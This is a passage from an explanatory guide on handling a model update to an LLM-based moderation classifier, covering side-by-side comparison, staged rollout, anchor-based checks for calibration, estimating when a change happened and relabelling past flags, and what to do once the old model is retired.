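If the old version is still available, the team should run both versions on the same live posts and act only on the old version's labels. This rules out data shift as the cause of any difference between the two sets of labels, and reviewers only have to label the posts on which the versions disagree. For a planned update, the team can run this comparison before switching.

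If the new version looks acceptable, the team can release it to a small share of users. Running the versions side by side shows how labels change, but not how many people appeal or whether reviewers can keep up. If those users write 1% of posts, the running example's update would cause about 200 extra wrong flags a day instead of 19,800. Even if the audit took the full 8.4 days to raise an alarm, the total would be about 1,700 instead of 166,000. The other users serve as a comparison group, since an election or a new meme affects both groups. Choosing users at random, instead of posts, also lets the team measure wrongful suspensions, which depend on several flags against one person.

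Whether to hold the update, roll it back or correct it depends on what changed. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use, with checks in this order:

| Finding on the anchors | Response |
|---|---|
| over half the scores are identical, or clearly good and bad items score almost alike | do not use the new version |
| the versions rank items less consistently than either does when it scores them twice | score the items again, or keep the old version |
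| more than 10% of items cross the cut-off | calibrate |

They set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the anchors crossed the cut-off, and the rule correctly recommended calibration. The figure for the full pool was 33%, so the anchors showed the right kind of change but badly understated its size. The 10% limit would also be useless for the moderation platform, where the versions disagree on only about 0.3% of posts, so the tolerance there has to be based on daily volume.

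If calibration isn't enough because the model now weighs the criteria differently, the team can add the missing rule to the instruction, for example that harsh criticism of code isn't toxic. It should test the new wording on anchors that weren't used to write it. Changing the instruction creates a new classifier, so the team also has to measure the error rates again and restart the bets.

### Repairing the labels already given

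Correcting the classifier doesn't correct the labels it has already produced. The alarm comes some time after the change, so the team has to estimate when the change happened. One way is to relabel a few thousand stored posts from each earlier day with the changed version. The new labels will differ from the stored ones by more than run-to-run noise can explain until the day of the change, after which nearly all of them will match.

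With an 8.4-day delay, the updated classifier would have labelled about 84 million posts. Running the old version on all of them would cost about $130,000 at the price Li gives. Running it only on the 1.3 million flagged posts would cost about $2,100 and would find the innocent posts that only the new version flagged. The platform can then restore those posts and recalculate any suspensions based on them. The cheaper rerun would not find violations that only the new version missed. A random sample with human labels can correct the total in published statistics without relabelling every post.

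### After the old model is gone

Once the provider retires the old model, the team can't roll back or run the two versions side by side on new posts. A rollback like Netflix's wouldn't help, because it restores old scoring instructions but not an old model.

When the old model is no longer available, the team still has its human labels and whatever model outputs it saved. It can run the new version on the old anchors and compare the results with the stored labels. It can also relabel its archive with the new version, so that a chart covering several years uses one classifier throughout. If it didn't keep the posts, it can only mark a break in the chart and correct each side separately, using human labels from the same period.

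If the new version isn't good enough, the team can try another provider's model or an openly published one, but it would have to evaluate that classifier too. In the meantime, the team can limit the harm by having people confirm flags before the platform removes a post, or by stopping automatic suspensions. At 160,300 flags a day, people probably couldn't confirm every one, so the platform might reserve human checks for the most serious penalties.

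The best preparation is the large set of stored labels described earlier, ideally with the old model's probabilities, because nobody can reconstruct the old model's labels for posts that arrive later.
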